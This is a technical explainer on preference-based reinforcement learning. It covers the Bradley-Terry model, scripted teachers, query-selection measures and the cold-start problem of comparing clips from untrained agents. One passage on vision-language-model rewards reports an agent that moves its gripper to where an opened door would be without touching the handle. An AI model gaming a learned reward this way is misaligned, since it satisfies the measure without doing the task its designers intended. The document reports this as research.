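# Informative trajectory comparisons in preference-based reinforcement learning and the role of diverse first samples

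## How an agent learns from comparisons of its behaviour

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a simulated robot or a program that plays video games, from a judge's opinions about which of two pieces of behaviour is better. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which gives a number for every action in every situation, and the agent adjusts its policy (the rule it uses to choose actions) to collect as much reward as it can. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write such a function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. A simple formula based on the robot's sensor readings will often reward behaviour that nobody wanted. But a person can usually tell a better attempt from a worse one, even if they cannot demonstrate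 the task or give an attempt a numerical score.

The judge sees only what the agent has done, so what the judge can teach depends on the agent's behaviour. At the start of training, there is little in that behaviour to judge.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the field to two groups that introduced it independently in 2011. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011), from one of those groups, tested the approach on a single robot in a maze and on two interacting robots. The robot demonstrated a policy, an expert ranked it against others, and the method used the rankings to estimate how good a policy was and to build the next candidates. *APRIL* (2012), by the same three researchers, continued the work with swarms of robots in mind. It points out that an expert can hardly design a reward for a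 swarm or demonstrate the right behaviour, but can still rank what the robots do. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) reduced the demonstrations to pairs of short clips that begin in the same state. The term "reinforcement learning from human feedback", familiar from the training of chatbots, came later and now usually covers more kinds of feedback than comparisons.

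### The loop

Most current methods follow the scheme of Christiano and colleagues. It runs as follows.

1. The agent acts in its environment under its current policy. Each run leaves a trajectory, the sequence of states the agent passed through and actions it took.
2. A program cuts short segments out of the trajectories and picks pairs of them. A pair put to the judge is a query. In the 2017 experiments the segments were video clips of one to two seconds.
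3. The judge says which segment is better, or that they are equally good, or that no comparison is possible. The program stores the pair with its answer and drops the pairs of the last kind.
4. A neural network, the reward model, learns to assign rewards to states and actions in such a way that the preferred segments come out with the higher totals.
5. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to maximise the reward that the model predicts.
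6. The changed policy produces new trajectories, and the process returns to the first step.

These steps can run at the same time. The agent keeps practising against the current reward model while the judge looks at clips, so a few hundred answers can guide millions of actions.

### From answers to a reward

Steps 3 and 4 need a rule that connects rewards to answers. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Let R(A) be the sum of predicted rewards over all steps of segment A, and R(B) the same for B. The probability that the judge prefers A is then

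P(A preferred) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))).

The predicted preference between two segments depends only on the difference between their total rewards, just as the gap between two chess players' ratings gives the odds of a win. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change this difference when the segments are equally long, which is why Christiano and colleagues rescaled the predicted rewards to a mean of zero and a fixed spread before training the agent on them.

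The reward model learns by minimising the cross-entropy loss, summed over all stored answers:

loss = −[ y(A) · ln P(A preferred) + y(B) · ln P(B preferred) ].

Here y(A) is 1 and y(B) is 0 if the judge chose A, the reverse if the judge chose B, and both are 0.5 for a tie.

In an invented example, segments A and B have three time steps each. The reward model gives the steps of A the values 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, a total of 1.2, and those of B the values 0.1, 0.0 and 0.1, a total of 0.2. The difference is 1.0, so the model predicts that the judge will choose A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 0.73. The loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31, if the judge chooses A, and −ln 0.27, about 1.31, if the judge chooses B. For a tie, it is 0.81. Training then raises the predicted rewards along the chosen segment and lowers them along the other. This adjustment is stronger when the model gave the judge's choice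 a lower probability, with a strength of 0.27 if the judge chooses A and 0.73 if the judge chooses B.

Comparing two similar clips takes a few seconds of the judge's time but hardly changes the reward model. If A and B contain nearly the same states and actions, the update raises and lowers the predicted reward for nearly the same inputs, and the two changes cancel.

Human judges sometimes make mistakes even on obvious pairs, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten is random, with either choice equally likely. This changes the 0.73 above to 0.71 and keeps the predicted probability from rising above 0.95. Each answer also applies to a segment as a whole. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (2026), a theoretical paper that still uses the Bradley-Terry rule, stresses that one bit of feedback per episode contains no direct information about which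 step earned the preference. The reward model can learn this only from comparisons of many segments that differ in different places.

### What made it practical, and where the first comparisons came from

The early systems were small. According to Christiano and colleagues, Akrour's group worked with at most four degrees of freedom or with small discrete problems, and could assume that reward was a linear function of hand-chosen features. The 2017 paper used neural networks for both the policy and the reward model, and applied them to simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and to Atari games played from raw images. Such agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so using the judge's feedback directly as the reward would have been impractical. With a learned reward model, people had to judge less than 1% of that experience.

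Using short clips also helped. Akrour's group had asked people to compare whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues used clips instead and collected roughly a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times as much human time, because their contractors needed only three to five seconds to answer an average query.

In eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human answers per task performed nearly as well as agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 answers each, were more mixed, and on Qbert the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward function, using 900 queries in under an hour.

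The first clips compared came from untrained policies. In the robotics tasks, a quarter of all comparisons showed segments from a randomly initialised policy network, or 175 queries on a budget of 700. In the Atari tasks, 500 of the 5,500 comparisons did, or about 9%. The researchers then trained the Atari reward model on these answers for 200 rounds before the agent began to learn, because they feared that an agent following an untrained reward model might settle irreversibly into bad behaviour.

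So the first comparisons mattered, but how well they worked is unknown. The researchers removed components of the method one at a time to see what each contributed, but they never tried a more varied opening batch. The paper does show that early clips alone are a poor basis for learning. When the researchers asked all their queries at the beginning of training, one Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless rallies.

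### Stored experience and relabelling

Step 5 is harder than it may seem, because a reinforcement learning algorithm normally assumes a fixed reward function, but here the reward changes every time the judge's answers update the model.

How much a shifting reward disrupts training depends on the kind of algorithm. On-policy algorithms train only on data from the current policy, then discard it. Off-policy algorithms keep past transitions (a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state) in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly, including those produced by much older versions of the policy. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, on-policy training is usually more stable, while off-policy training gets more out of the same data. Christiano and colleagues chose on-policy algorithms because they cope better with a shifting reward, although they need a lot of new experience.

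*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) introduced a simple way to use off-policy learning. Each reward in a replay buffer comes from the reward model in use when it was stored, so it can become out of date. Suppose an early model gave 0.8 to a step in which a robot lunged forward and fell, and the judge's later answers lowered the model's reward for that step to 0.1. The agent would still learn from the stored 0.8 that lunging earns a high reward. *PEBBLE* therefore recalculates the reward of every stored transition each time the reward model changes. This requires no new experience or answers, because the stored states and actions remain valid.

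In a test on a simulated four-legged walker with 1,400 queries, relabelling alone improved performance considerably. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this method, alternating updates of the reward model and policy and relabelling the buffer each time the reward model changes.

The program also draws the segments for its queries from the buffer. Whatever the agent did early on stays available to show to the judge, but the program has a limited choice of segments if the agent did little.

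### Scripted teachers

Most experiments in this field use a scripted teacher instead of a person to answer the queries. This teacher is a program with access to the true reward of a benchmark task. The agent is never given that reward, but researchers can use it afterwards to measure how well the agent did. They can also repeat a run many times without paying anyone to answer queries.

A program that always picks the segment with more reward is an idealized substitute for a person. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) therefore defined six simulated teachers in *B-Pref*, a benchmark of walking and manipulation tasks. One teacher is perfect, and the other five each have one flaw.

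| Teacher | How it answers | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle (perfect) | Prefers the segment with more true reward, however small the gap | β → ∞ |
| Stoc (noisy) | Draws its answer at random from the Bradley-Terry probability | β = 1 |
| Mistake | Answers as the Oracle does, then flips the answer one time in ten | ε = 0.1 |
| Skip | Discards the query if neither segment reaches a minimum reward | skip threshold above 0 |
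| Equal (tie-giving) | Declares a tie if the two totals are close | tie threshold above 0 |
| Myopic (short-sighted) | Counts late steps more than early ones | γ = 0.9 |

The constant β multiplies the rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula. When β is zero, the teacher chooses at random, and as β grows, its answers become certain. The Myopic teacher gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the step after it, so in a segment of 50 steps, the first step has about 0.6% of the weight of the last.

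Both algorithms in the benchmark did reasonably well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers and often badly with Mistake and Stoc. On the four-legged walker, teachers that skipped comparisons or declared ties were more useful than Oracle, the perfect teacher. Making a teacher choose between two equally good segments apparently does some harm.

The thresholds of the Skip and Equal teachers are a tenth of what the current policy earns on average over a stretch as long as the segment. Where random behaviour earns almost nothing, the thresholds are close to zero early in training, so both teachers answer almost like the Oracle when a person would most want to click "tie" or "can't tell". Experiments with scripted teachers therefore probably understate the trouble with early queries.

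Christiano and colleagues compared human and scripted answers over whole training runs. In their robotics tasks, human answers ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones to equally efficient, except on a task with a four-legged "ant". There, human answers worked clearly better, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer an upright robot.

### The circular problem

Good queries need varied behaviour. An agent normally acquires varied behaviour through training, and the training needs a reward model, which needs good queries.

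Lee and colleagues describe the start of this circle in the PEBBLE paper. An untrained agent acts at random, reaches only a small part of the state space available to it, and does nothing coherent. Its queries are limited and probably hard to judge, so it needs many of them before it shows any progress. Wilson and colleagues had earlier remarked that judgements between similar trajectories are hard for an expert and prone to error.

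The proof in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) treats a comparison as informative about a relevant kind of behaviour only if one segment shows that behaviour and the other does not. If there is only one relevant kind and 1% of segments show it, a random pair is informative about 2% of the time, compared with 50% if half the segments show it. If no segments show it, no pair can be informative, however the pairs are chosen.

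That definition is strict, because an agent can still learn something from two clips of a robot falling over if the robot falls a little further in the right direction in one of them. The agents of 2017 did learn from this kind of start. The circle seems to make learning less efficient rather than impossible, and the effect should be greatest where random behaviour almost never makes progress on the task.

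Most solutions to the cold-start problem use something that does not depend on the judge. PEBBLE lets the agent explore without any task reward before the first query. *UBP2* (2026) lists others in recent use: seed interactions, a reward model trained on similar tasks, and recorded demonstrations. UBP2 uses none of these and relies on uncertainty-driven exploration, arguing that starting from nothing is a more realistic test of how much an agent can learn from few answers.

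## How to measure what one comparison teaches

Choosing queries well, or deciding whether a more varied first batch is worth the effort, requires a measure of how much an answer teaches. The most common is information gain, which measures in bits how much an answer reduces uncertainty about the reward. Fisher information measures how informative the answer is about each part of the reward. The expected value of information measures how much the answer is expected to improve the agent's behavior, which the other two do not measure.

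### Information gain

Suppose the learner (the program that trains the reward model) has several candidate reward functions and a probability for each. An answer from the judge makes some candidates more probable and others less. Entropy measures the uncertainty in these probabilities. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, a toss that comes up heads 95% of the time has 0.29 bits, and an outcome that is sure to happen has 0 bits. The information gain of a query is how much the judge's answer should lower the entropy of the candidates on average.

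Computing this directly is awkward, because a reward function can have thousands of parameters. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) used an equivalent form that requires only the entropy of the answer:

information gain = H(answer) − average over candidates of H(answer, given that candidate).

The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the judge will choose. The second is the randomness that would remain in the choice even if the learner knew the judge's reward. A query scores well if the learner is unsure of the answer and the judge is sure of it.

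*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) illustrates the second term with a household robot that has to learn how fast to reach for plates. At first, any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally plausible. A choice between 4.9 and 5.1 would cut the range in half if the answer were reliable, but no person can see the difference. Both terms are then close to 1 bit, so subtracting the second from the first leaves almost no information.

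A choice between two clips yields at most 1 bit of information. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, give this limit as the reason learning from comparisons takes so many of them. A pair of identical clips always yields the minimum, zero bits, yet volume removal, an older measure, gives such pairs its highest score.

### A worked example with two possible rewards

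In one example, a learner has two equally likely candidates for the reward function a judge uses to compare clips of a walking robot. One gives a point for each metre the robot moves right, and the other gives a point for each metre it moves left. Both subtract three points for a fall. The Bradley-Terry model then gives these results for three pairs of clips.

| How clip A differs from clip B | Reward gap if "right" / if "left" | Chance of choosing A | H(answer) | Average H given the candidate | Information gain |
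|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends 10 cm further right | +0.1 / −0.1 | 52.5% / 47.5% | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.002 bits |
| Ends 3 m further right | +3 / −3 | 95.3% / 4.7% | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.72 bits |
| Robot stays up, but falls in B | +3 / +3 | 95.3% / 95.3% | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0 bits |

The 10 cm pair is typical of an untrained agent. In both clips the robot collapses and twitches, and in one it happens to end up slightly further along. If the judge picks that clip, the learner's confidence in "right" rises from 50% to 52.5%. The same answer about the 3 m pair would raise it to 95.3%. To reach 95.3% from 10 cm pairs alone, the learner would need about 540 answers on average, which would take roughly 30 to 45 minutes at the three to five seconds per query that Christiano and colleagues reported.

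The pair with the fall is just as easy for the judge as the 3 m pair, but the learner could already predict the answer. Some methods pick the pair with the largest predicted gap, where answers should be more reliable. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) calls this maximum difference sampling. In this example, it might well choose the pair with the fall, which would teach the learner nothing.

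Either entropy term alone is also a poor guide. H(answer) is 1 bit for both the 10 cm pair and the 3 m pair, although the 3 m pair is 400 times as informative. The average entropy given the candidate is even worse, since it is highest for the 10 cm pair. Several published systems have picked queries by the average entropy of an ensemble's predictions, and Kaufmann and colleagues object that this favours the pairs that a person finds hardest.

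Information gain also shrinks as learning proceeds. After one answer about the 3 m pair, a second query of the same kind yields only 0.16 bits because the learner can already predict the answer fairly well.

### Estimating the gain for a neural reward model

A real learner has no list of two candidates, but it can approximate one's role with a sample of reward models, such as an ensemble of separately trained networks. Suppose five networks give probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 that clip A is preferred. The mean probability, 0.56, has an entropy of 0.99 bits, and the five separate entropies average 0.75 bits. The estimated gain is the difference, 0.24 bits. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) treats this gain as one of two ways to value a query. The other is plain disagreement between the models.

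Five networks are a small sample. Zhou and Biyik instead draw 100 reward models, by tracking uncertainty in only 200 combinations of the network's parameters and updating it after every answer. They compared five ways of representing uncertainty on 12 simulated control tasks, with 60 queries each and a scripted teacher that sampled its answers from the Bradley-Terry probabilities. Only information gain did at least as well as random querying with all five representations. Disagreement and entropy each did worse than random querying with at least one.

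These estimates are all of little use until the judge has answered some comparisons. Before then, the networks in an ensemble differ only in their random starting weights, so their disagreement reflects nothing about the judge's preferences.

Some evidence suggests that information gain favours questions people find easy, although the formula has no separate term for ease. Bıyık and colleagues asked 15 people to answer queries about a simulated car and a simulated tossing robot, and 12 people to answer queries about a real robot arm. Each participant got 15 questions chosen by information gain and 15 by volume removal, in random order. They rated the information-gain questions as clearly easier in all three settings. However, volume removal tends to produce near-identical options, so it is fairly easy to beat on this measure.

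### Which parts of the reward an answer concerns

Information gain is a single number for the whole reward, so it doesn't show which parts of the reward an answer tells us about. An answer may settle whether the judge wants the robot to go right but tell us nothing about whether it should stand up. Fisher information shows this difference, and it is simple to derive if the reward is a weighted sum of features.

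Let the features of a clip be quantities such as metres travelled and average torso height, and let w be the list of weights the judge attaches to them. Let x be the features of clip A minus those of clip B. The reward gap is then w·x, the sum of each weight times the corresponding difference, and p is the Bradley-Terry probability that the judge picks A.

1. The log-likelihood of an answer is the cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed: y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p), where y is 1 for A and 0 for B.
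2. Its slope with respect to the weights is (y − p)x, the strength of the training update described earlier times the feature difference.
3. Fisher information is the average of this slope times its own transpose. The average of (y − p)² is p(1 − p), the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, so

Fisher information of a query = p(1 − p) · x xᵀ.

The outer product x xᵀ is a table whose entry in row i and column j is the product of the differences in features i and j. After many answers, the inverse of the sum of the tables from all queries approximates the variances and covariances of the errors in the estimated weights.

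Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use this formula to pick comparisons for the reward models of chatbots. These models are neural networks with a linear last layer, so the activations that feed into that layer can serve as the features. The formula favours pairs whose features differ widely and whose outcome is uncertain. In their tests of eight scoring rules on two datasets and three language models, two rules that maximise the determinant of the Fisher matrix performed best and most consistently.

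Comparing near-identical clips teaches little because the feature difference x is squared in the formula for information. Suppose the true weight on distance is 1. A pair that differs by 1 m contributes 0.197 to the information about this weight, and a pair that differs by 10 cm contributes 0.0025. A tenfold smaller difference therefore cuts the information by a factor of 79. The factor is not quite 100 because p(1 − p) is slightly higher for the closer pair, but that term can never exceed 0.25, so it cannot make up for a small x.

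Information gain leads to the same conclusion. When the learner's uncertainty about the gap is small, the gain in bits is approximately p(1 − p)/(2 ln 2) times the variance of the gap across candidates. For the 10 cm pair in the worked example, this is 0.25/(2 × 0.693) × 0.01, or 0.0018 bits, which matches the exact figure.

To apply the Fisher formula, the learner takes p from its current reward model. Before the first answer, the untrained model predicts p near 0.5 for every pair, so the formula gives the highest scores to the pairs that differ most, in as many features as possible.

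### Why the pool limits what selection can do

Suppose every clip in the query pool shows a robot lying on the ground, and the clips differ only in how far the robot slid. If the two features are distance and torso height, the feature difference between any two clips has the form (c, 0). The sum of the Fisher tables then has a positive entry for distance and zeros everywhere else. Weights of (1, 0), for a judge who doesn't care whether the robot stands, and (1, 5), for a judge who cares a great deal, predict the same probability for every pair in the pool, so no number of answers can distinguish them, whichever pairs are chosen.

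The same happens if two features always change together. If every robot that slides a metre further also ends up with its torso one unit lower, the answers depend only on the first weight minus the second, so weights of (1, 0) and (3, 2) explain them equally well. A neural reward model will still produce a number for a standing robot, but that number comes from the network's initial parameters and how it happens to generalise.

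Real pools are rarely this flat, but small variation in a feature still limits what selection can achieve. If no two clips differ by more than d in some feature, one answer contributes at most d²/4 to the information about its weight, because p(1 − p) is at most 1/4. After n answers, the standard error of the weight is at least about 2/(d√n). With d = 0.1 and the 700 answers that Christiano and colleagues collected per robotics task, this minimum is 0.76. A true weight of 1 would be hard to tell from zero, even if the selection rule always found the best available pair. Doubling the variation in the pool halves this minimum error, while getting the same improvement from more answers would take four times as many.

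Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn this reasoning into an algorithm that builds the whole pool before anyone answers a query. The algorithm first learns how the environment responds to actions. It then repeatedly finds two policies whose average features differ in the direction that the earlier pairs cover least, and records a trajectory from each. For linear rewards, Zhan and colleagues prove a bound on the number of answers that suffice to learn a nearly optimal policy. The bound grows with the square of the number of features but doesn't depend on the complexity of the environment's dynamics. The proof assumes that the features are known in advance and that the program can search over all policies, so the result is more useful for understanding what a good pool looks like than for training a robot.

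Random behaviour can produce a usable pool of trajectories. Bıyık and colleagues drew their queries from 500,000 pairs of trajectories with uniformly random actions, and learned the rewards of four simulated tasks from them. But a car or a robot arm moves whatever the inputs are, and the researchers had rescaled the features so that each varied equally under random actions. Random actions are less suited to a legged robot that has to balance before it can do anything else.

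### How large the difference should be

Larger feature differences help only up to a point, because p(1 − p) falls towards zero as the difference grows. The best size for the difference depends on what the learner still has to find out.

When the learner knows the sign of a single weight w but not its size, one comparison provides Fisher information x²p(1 − p) about that weight. Since the gap g equals w times x, this is g²p(1 − p) divided by w², so the best query maximises g²p(1 − p). Setting the derivative to zero gives g · tanh(g/2) = 2, which holds at a gap of about 2.4, where the judge picks the better clip about 92% of the time.

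If only the sign is in doubt, as in the example with "right" and "left", the gain is 1 bit minus the entropy of the judge's choice given the sign. The gain keeps rising as the gap grows, because a bigger gap makes the judge more reliable, while the choice remains unpredictable to a learner that doesn't know the sign.

| Reward gap | Better clip wins | Gain about the sign (bits) | Information about the size, g²p(1 − p) |
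|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.996 | 0.02 |

To estimate the size of the weight to within 10%, the learner needs about 230 answers at a gap of 2.4, about 4,700 at a gap of 8, and about 40,000 at a gap of 0.1. At a gap of 8, the judge picks the better clip almost every time, and would still do so if the weight were half or twice as large. The learner can infer the size only from how often the judge picks the worse clip. Kaufmann and colleagues likewise note that, in general, a noisy judge's error rate reflects the strength of a preference, while a perfectly consistent judge's answers reveal only the order of preference.

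The best gap of 2.4 depends on the judge making errors the way the Bradley-Terry model assumes. If one answer in ten is random regardless of the gap, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the best gap falls to about 2 and the information per answer drops by almost 40%. An answer can then give at most 0.71 bits about a sign, however different the clips are.

The size of the weights matters less than the table may suggest. As *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) notes, multiplying all weights by the same positive number leaves every true preference unchanged. It also leaves the best policy unchanged. The learner needs the sign of each weight and the ratios between them, such as how much energy a metre of progress is worth. It can learn a ratio from comparisons that each reveal the sign of a difference in value. For example, a choice between a clip that covers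 10 m more and a clip that uses 20 units less energy shows whether a metre is worth more than two units, and further pairs of this kind can narrow down the ratio. This requires clips in which distance and energy vary separately, which an untrained agent may not supply. For the first queries, when even the signs are unknown, the arithmetic supports choosing the largest contrasts in the pool.

### What a tie teaches

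If the judge declares a tie, the training update becomes (0.5 − p)x. A tie between two near-identical clips changes almost nothing, because p is close to 0.5 and x is close to zero. But if the clips clearly differ, the tie pulls the predicted gap towards zero, and the model learns that the visible difference doesn't matter to the judge.

Bıyık and colleagues model ties with a threshold δ, the smallest gap the judge can perceive:

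The probability of a tie is P(tie) = (exp(2δ) − 1) · P(A) · P(B), where P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(B) − R(A))) and P(B) is the same expression with A and B swapped.

With δ = 1, the value used in the experiments, two equally good clips produce a tie 46% of the time, and clips with a gap of 3 produce a tie 10% of the time. Suppose the robot walks equally far in both clips but swings its arms only in clip A, and the learner assigns equal probability to the judge being indifferent to the arm swinging (a gap of 0) and liking it (a gap of 3). A tie raises the probability of indifference from 50% to 82%. The expected information gain of the query is 0.31 bits, compared with 0.21 bits if the judge has to choose a clip.

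A tie gives no information about whether the judge wants the robot to go right or left, because both candidates make a tie equally likely. Allowing ties still raises the gain from the 3 m pair slightly, from 0.72 to 0.77 bits, because some answers that would have been wrong become ties and the share of wrong choices falls from 4.7% to 1.8%. The gain from the 10 cm pair stays at about 0.002 bits.

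### What an answer is worth to the policy

The purpose of a query is better behaviour, and knowledge of the reward is only a means to it. The expected value of information (EVOI) measures the purpose directly. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019), a paper on recommendations for users, defines it as the expected utility of the best recommendation after the answer minus that of the best recommendation now. With policies in place of recommendations, this becomes:

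EVOI = average over possible answers of (expected reward of the best policy after that answer) − (expected reward of the best policy now).

Suppose the robot in the right-or-left example earns 10 points for walking 10 m in the correct direction, loses 10 for walking 10 m the other way, and earns 1 for standing still. Before any comparison, both directions are equally likely to be correct, so walking has an expected reward of 0 and the best policy is to stand still. An answer about the 3 m pair makes the learner 95.3% sure of a direction. Walking that way is then worth 9.05 points on average, so the EVOI is 8.05. After an answer about the 10 cm pair, walking in the likelier direction is worth only 0.5 points on average, so standing still remains the best policy and the EVOI is zero.

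That zero is somewhat misleading, because three such answers in the same direction would make walking the better choice. The formula covers only the next query, so it leaves out the value of answers that change the choice only in combination. Planning a whole sequence of queries would avoid this but is much harder, and the 2019 paper also plans only one step ahead.

An answer can also be informative but have no value. Suppose two candidate reward functions both rank walking upright highest but differ on which of two ways of falling is worse. Comparing the two falls could yield 0.72 bits about the reward without changing the best policy. Early clips tend to produce such comparisons. In practice the answer might still help, since an agent learning to walk may first have to learn to fall less badly, but EVOI doesn't account for how the agent reaches its best policy. Queries about behaviour that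 the policy no longer shows can be wasteful for a related reason.

Many different rewards lead to the same behaviour, so a comparison that only tells such rewards apart is wasted. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) presents a method meant to avoid this waste without computing the expected value of information (EVOI). The method chooses comparisons to identify the right group of equivalent rewards, not the exact reward. Two rewards can count as equivalent if, for example, they rank all behaviours in the same order. The method outperformed ordinary information gain in a synthetic task, an assistive robotics task and a language task.

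The expected value of information (EVOI) is intractable to compute for most agents. For each of the two possible answers to every candidate pair, the learner would have to update its beliefs and then find the best policy under them, which takes a full run of reinforcement learning. Choosing a single query from 1,000 candidate pairs would therefore take 2,000 training runs.

In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) made the calculation feasible with several shortcuts. They first trained an agent on a range of possible tasks so that it could estimate the value of any action under each task. To account for a hypothetical answer, their method reweights these estimates instead of training a new policy, and it assumes no further queries will follow. The robot asks a question only if the EVOI exceeds a threshold. In a driving simulation, this gave better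 scores with fewer queries than asking at random or asking whenever uncertainty was high. The approach needs an agent that is already competent at many related tasks, so it is of little use for an untrained agent.

In the experiments of Zhou and Biyik, gaining more information about the reward did not lead to better policies. The five methods differed in how well their reward models predicted held-out answers, but the policies trained on rewards from all the actively trained models performed about the same, and equal to or slightly below policies trained on the true reward. However, the policies learned from fixed datasets, some of which contained expert behaviour, and there was little room left for a better reward to improve performance.

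*Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) simulates educational testing in which judges compare pairs of essays to rank them. It tests a simple entropy rule against rules that estimate how much one answer would improve the final result. The entropy rule recovered the ranking best when the answers had low or moderate noise, but at the highest noise levels, a rule aimed at separating the items more clearly did better. Comparisons of an untrained agent's clips are also relatively noisy, so the choice of measure may matter most for the first queries. The parallel is limited, though, because essays already differ in quality before anyone compares them.

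## What people and models can tell from clips of a weak agent

The error rates used so far came from the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the judge's reliability depends only on the difference in reward between two clips. But real judges look at videos or pictures. Early in training, these often show little about the task, and what they do show can be misleading.

### What an untrained agent shows

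Meta-World, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm at a table, gives a simple example. At each step, the policy tells the gripper how far to move along each of three axes. An untrained policy picks these moves more or less at random, so they mostly cancel out. If each move is independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between a full step one way and a full step the other, then after 50 moves the gripper is typically about four full steps from its starting point along each axis (the square root of 50/3). A gripper that kept going in one direction would be 50 steps away. On video, the random arm trembles near where it started. Random forces on a legged robot's joints cancel in much the same way, and the robot falls over and twitches on the ground.

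Clips of a weak agent usually lack any task event, such as a drawer moving or a button going down. To open a drawer, the gripper has to reach the handle, hook it and pull, in that order. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FuRL*, trained agents on ten Meta-World tasks, rewarding them only for success. After a million steps, a standard algorithm could close a drawer every time, but its success rate was 0% at pressing a button from above, pushing an object to a target, picking up and placing an object, and inserting a peg. Random movement can close a drawer because it takes only one shove. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, saw a similar split between runs of the same task, in which agents that reached the goal by chance soon learned the task and many others never reached it.

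An agent of this kind has nothing to learn from until its first success, so these results roughly show how rarely undirected movement completes a task. On the harder tasks, the query pool may contain no clips of success when the first questions are asked.

### Why pairs of these clips are hard to judge

In the drawer task, two early clips may look alike, with the gripper trembling in mid-air in both. The judge can only guess, but the guess does little harm because it hardly changes the reward model.

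Other pairs look quite different for reasons unrelated to the task. For example, the gripper might drift left in one clip and right in the other, while the drawer stays shut in both. A guess about this pair does more damage than a guess about two similar clips, because the reward model adjusts in proportion to the difference between the clips. The model may learn to assign higher reward when the gripper is on the left.

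An agent can also appear to be making progress when it is not. Fu and colleagues trained an agent with rewards from a vision-language model, which processes both images and text. The rewards measured how well each image matched the written instruction. In the door-opening task, the agent moved its gripper to where it would be after opening the door, but never touched the handle. This agent had been learning for some time, but an untrained arm that drifted to the same place would score equally well.

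Sometimes the judge can see exactly what happened in both clips, and both are failures. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *RL-VLM-F* when they asked a vision-language model to rate single images of the drawer task from 0 to 1. A reward model trained on the ratings gave zero reward throughout, even for an expert opening the drawer. They think the reward model learned to predict zero for everything because most images seen during training had been rated zero.

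Whether two failures are equally bad depends on the question asked. One of Wang and colleagues' instructions was to minimise the distance between a cube and a hole. By that measure, neither image is better if the cube hasn't moved in either. They also made the robot arm invisible in the Meta-World images so that the model would concentrate on the object. This probably helps once the agent can move the object, but it removes the only thing that changes before then. Müller and Kudenko decided which image was really better by comparing the object's distance from its goal and, if that was the same, the gripper's distance from the object. By this standard, one of two clips is usually better even if the drawer stays closed in both.

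Comparisons between failures can be useful. Before the first success, Fu and colleagues' method ranks unsuccessful images by how closely they resemble a picture of the completed task, and trains its reward to follow that ranking. The average success rate over the ten tasks was 76% with this step and 70% without it. The difference came entirely from two tasks with five runs each, so it is only weak evidence that some failures are closer to success than others and that a judge with a suitable standard can tell which ones are.

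### What people can tell

*S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2024) found that people's choices between two clips agreed with the true reward less often as the difference in the clips' true return, or total reward, got smaller. The labellers watched pairs of clips of simulated robots that learn to walk or run, each lasting 50 time steps or 1.5 seconds. They picked the clip that better followed a written instruction, such as to run as fast as possible, and answered 60 queries for each size of difference in return.

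This experiment is better evidence for the general trend than for any particular accuracy. With 60 answers, an observed agreement of 75% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and two rates have to differ by roughly 15 to 18 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The labellers were the researchers themselves, who knew the tasks well and probably did better than hired strangers would. Mu and colleagues don't state how many researchers labelled clips or how well trained the agents in the clips were.

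The tasks also made judging easier. In a running task, speed is both the main source of reward and the most visible feature of the clip, so a large difference in reward is easy to see. Differences in reward can be harder to see in manipulation tasks. A gripper one centimetre from a handle and a gripper that has just hooked it may look almost the same on video, although the second is much closer to opening the drawer.

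The labellers' instructions included rules for pairs in which both robots fail. For the two-legged walker, an upright robot beats a fallen one, and if both or neither are upright, the one moving faster to the right wins. Such rules let a person judge pairs that would otherwise be ties. But if the walker is untrained and neither robot stands, almost every answer depends on speed. A reward model could learn from these answers that sliding to the right on the ground is good, well before any comparison shows that standing matters more.

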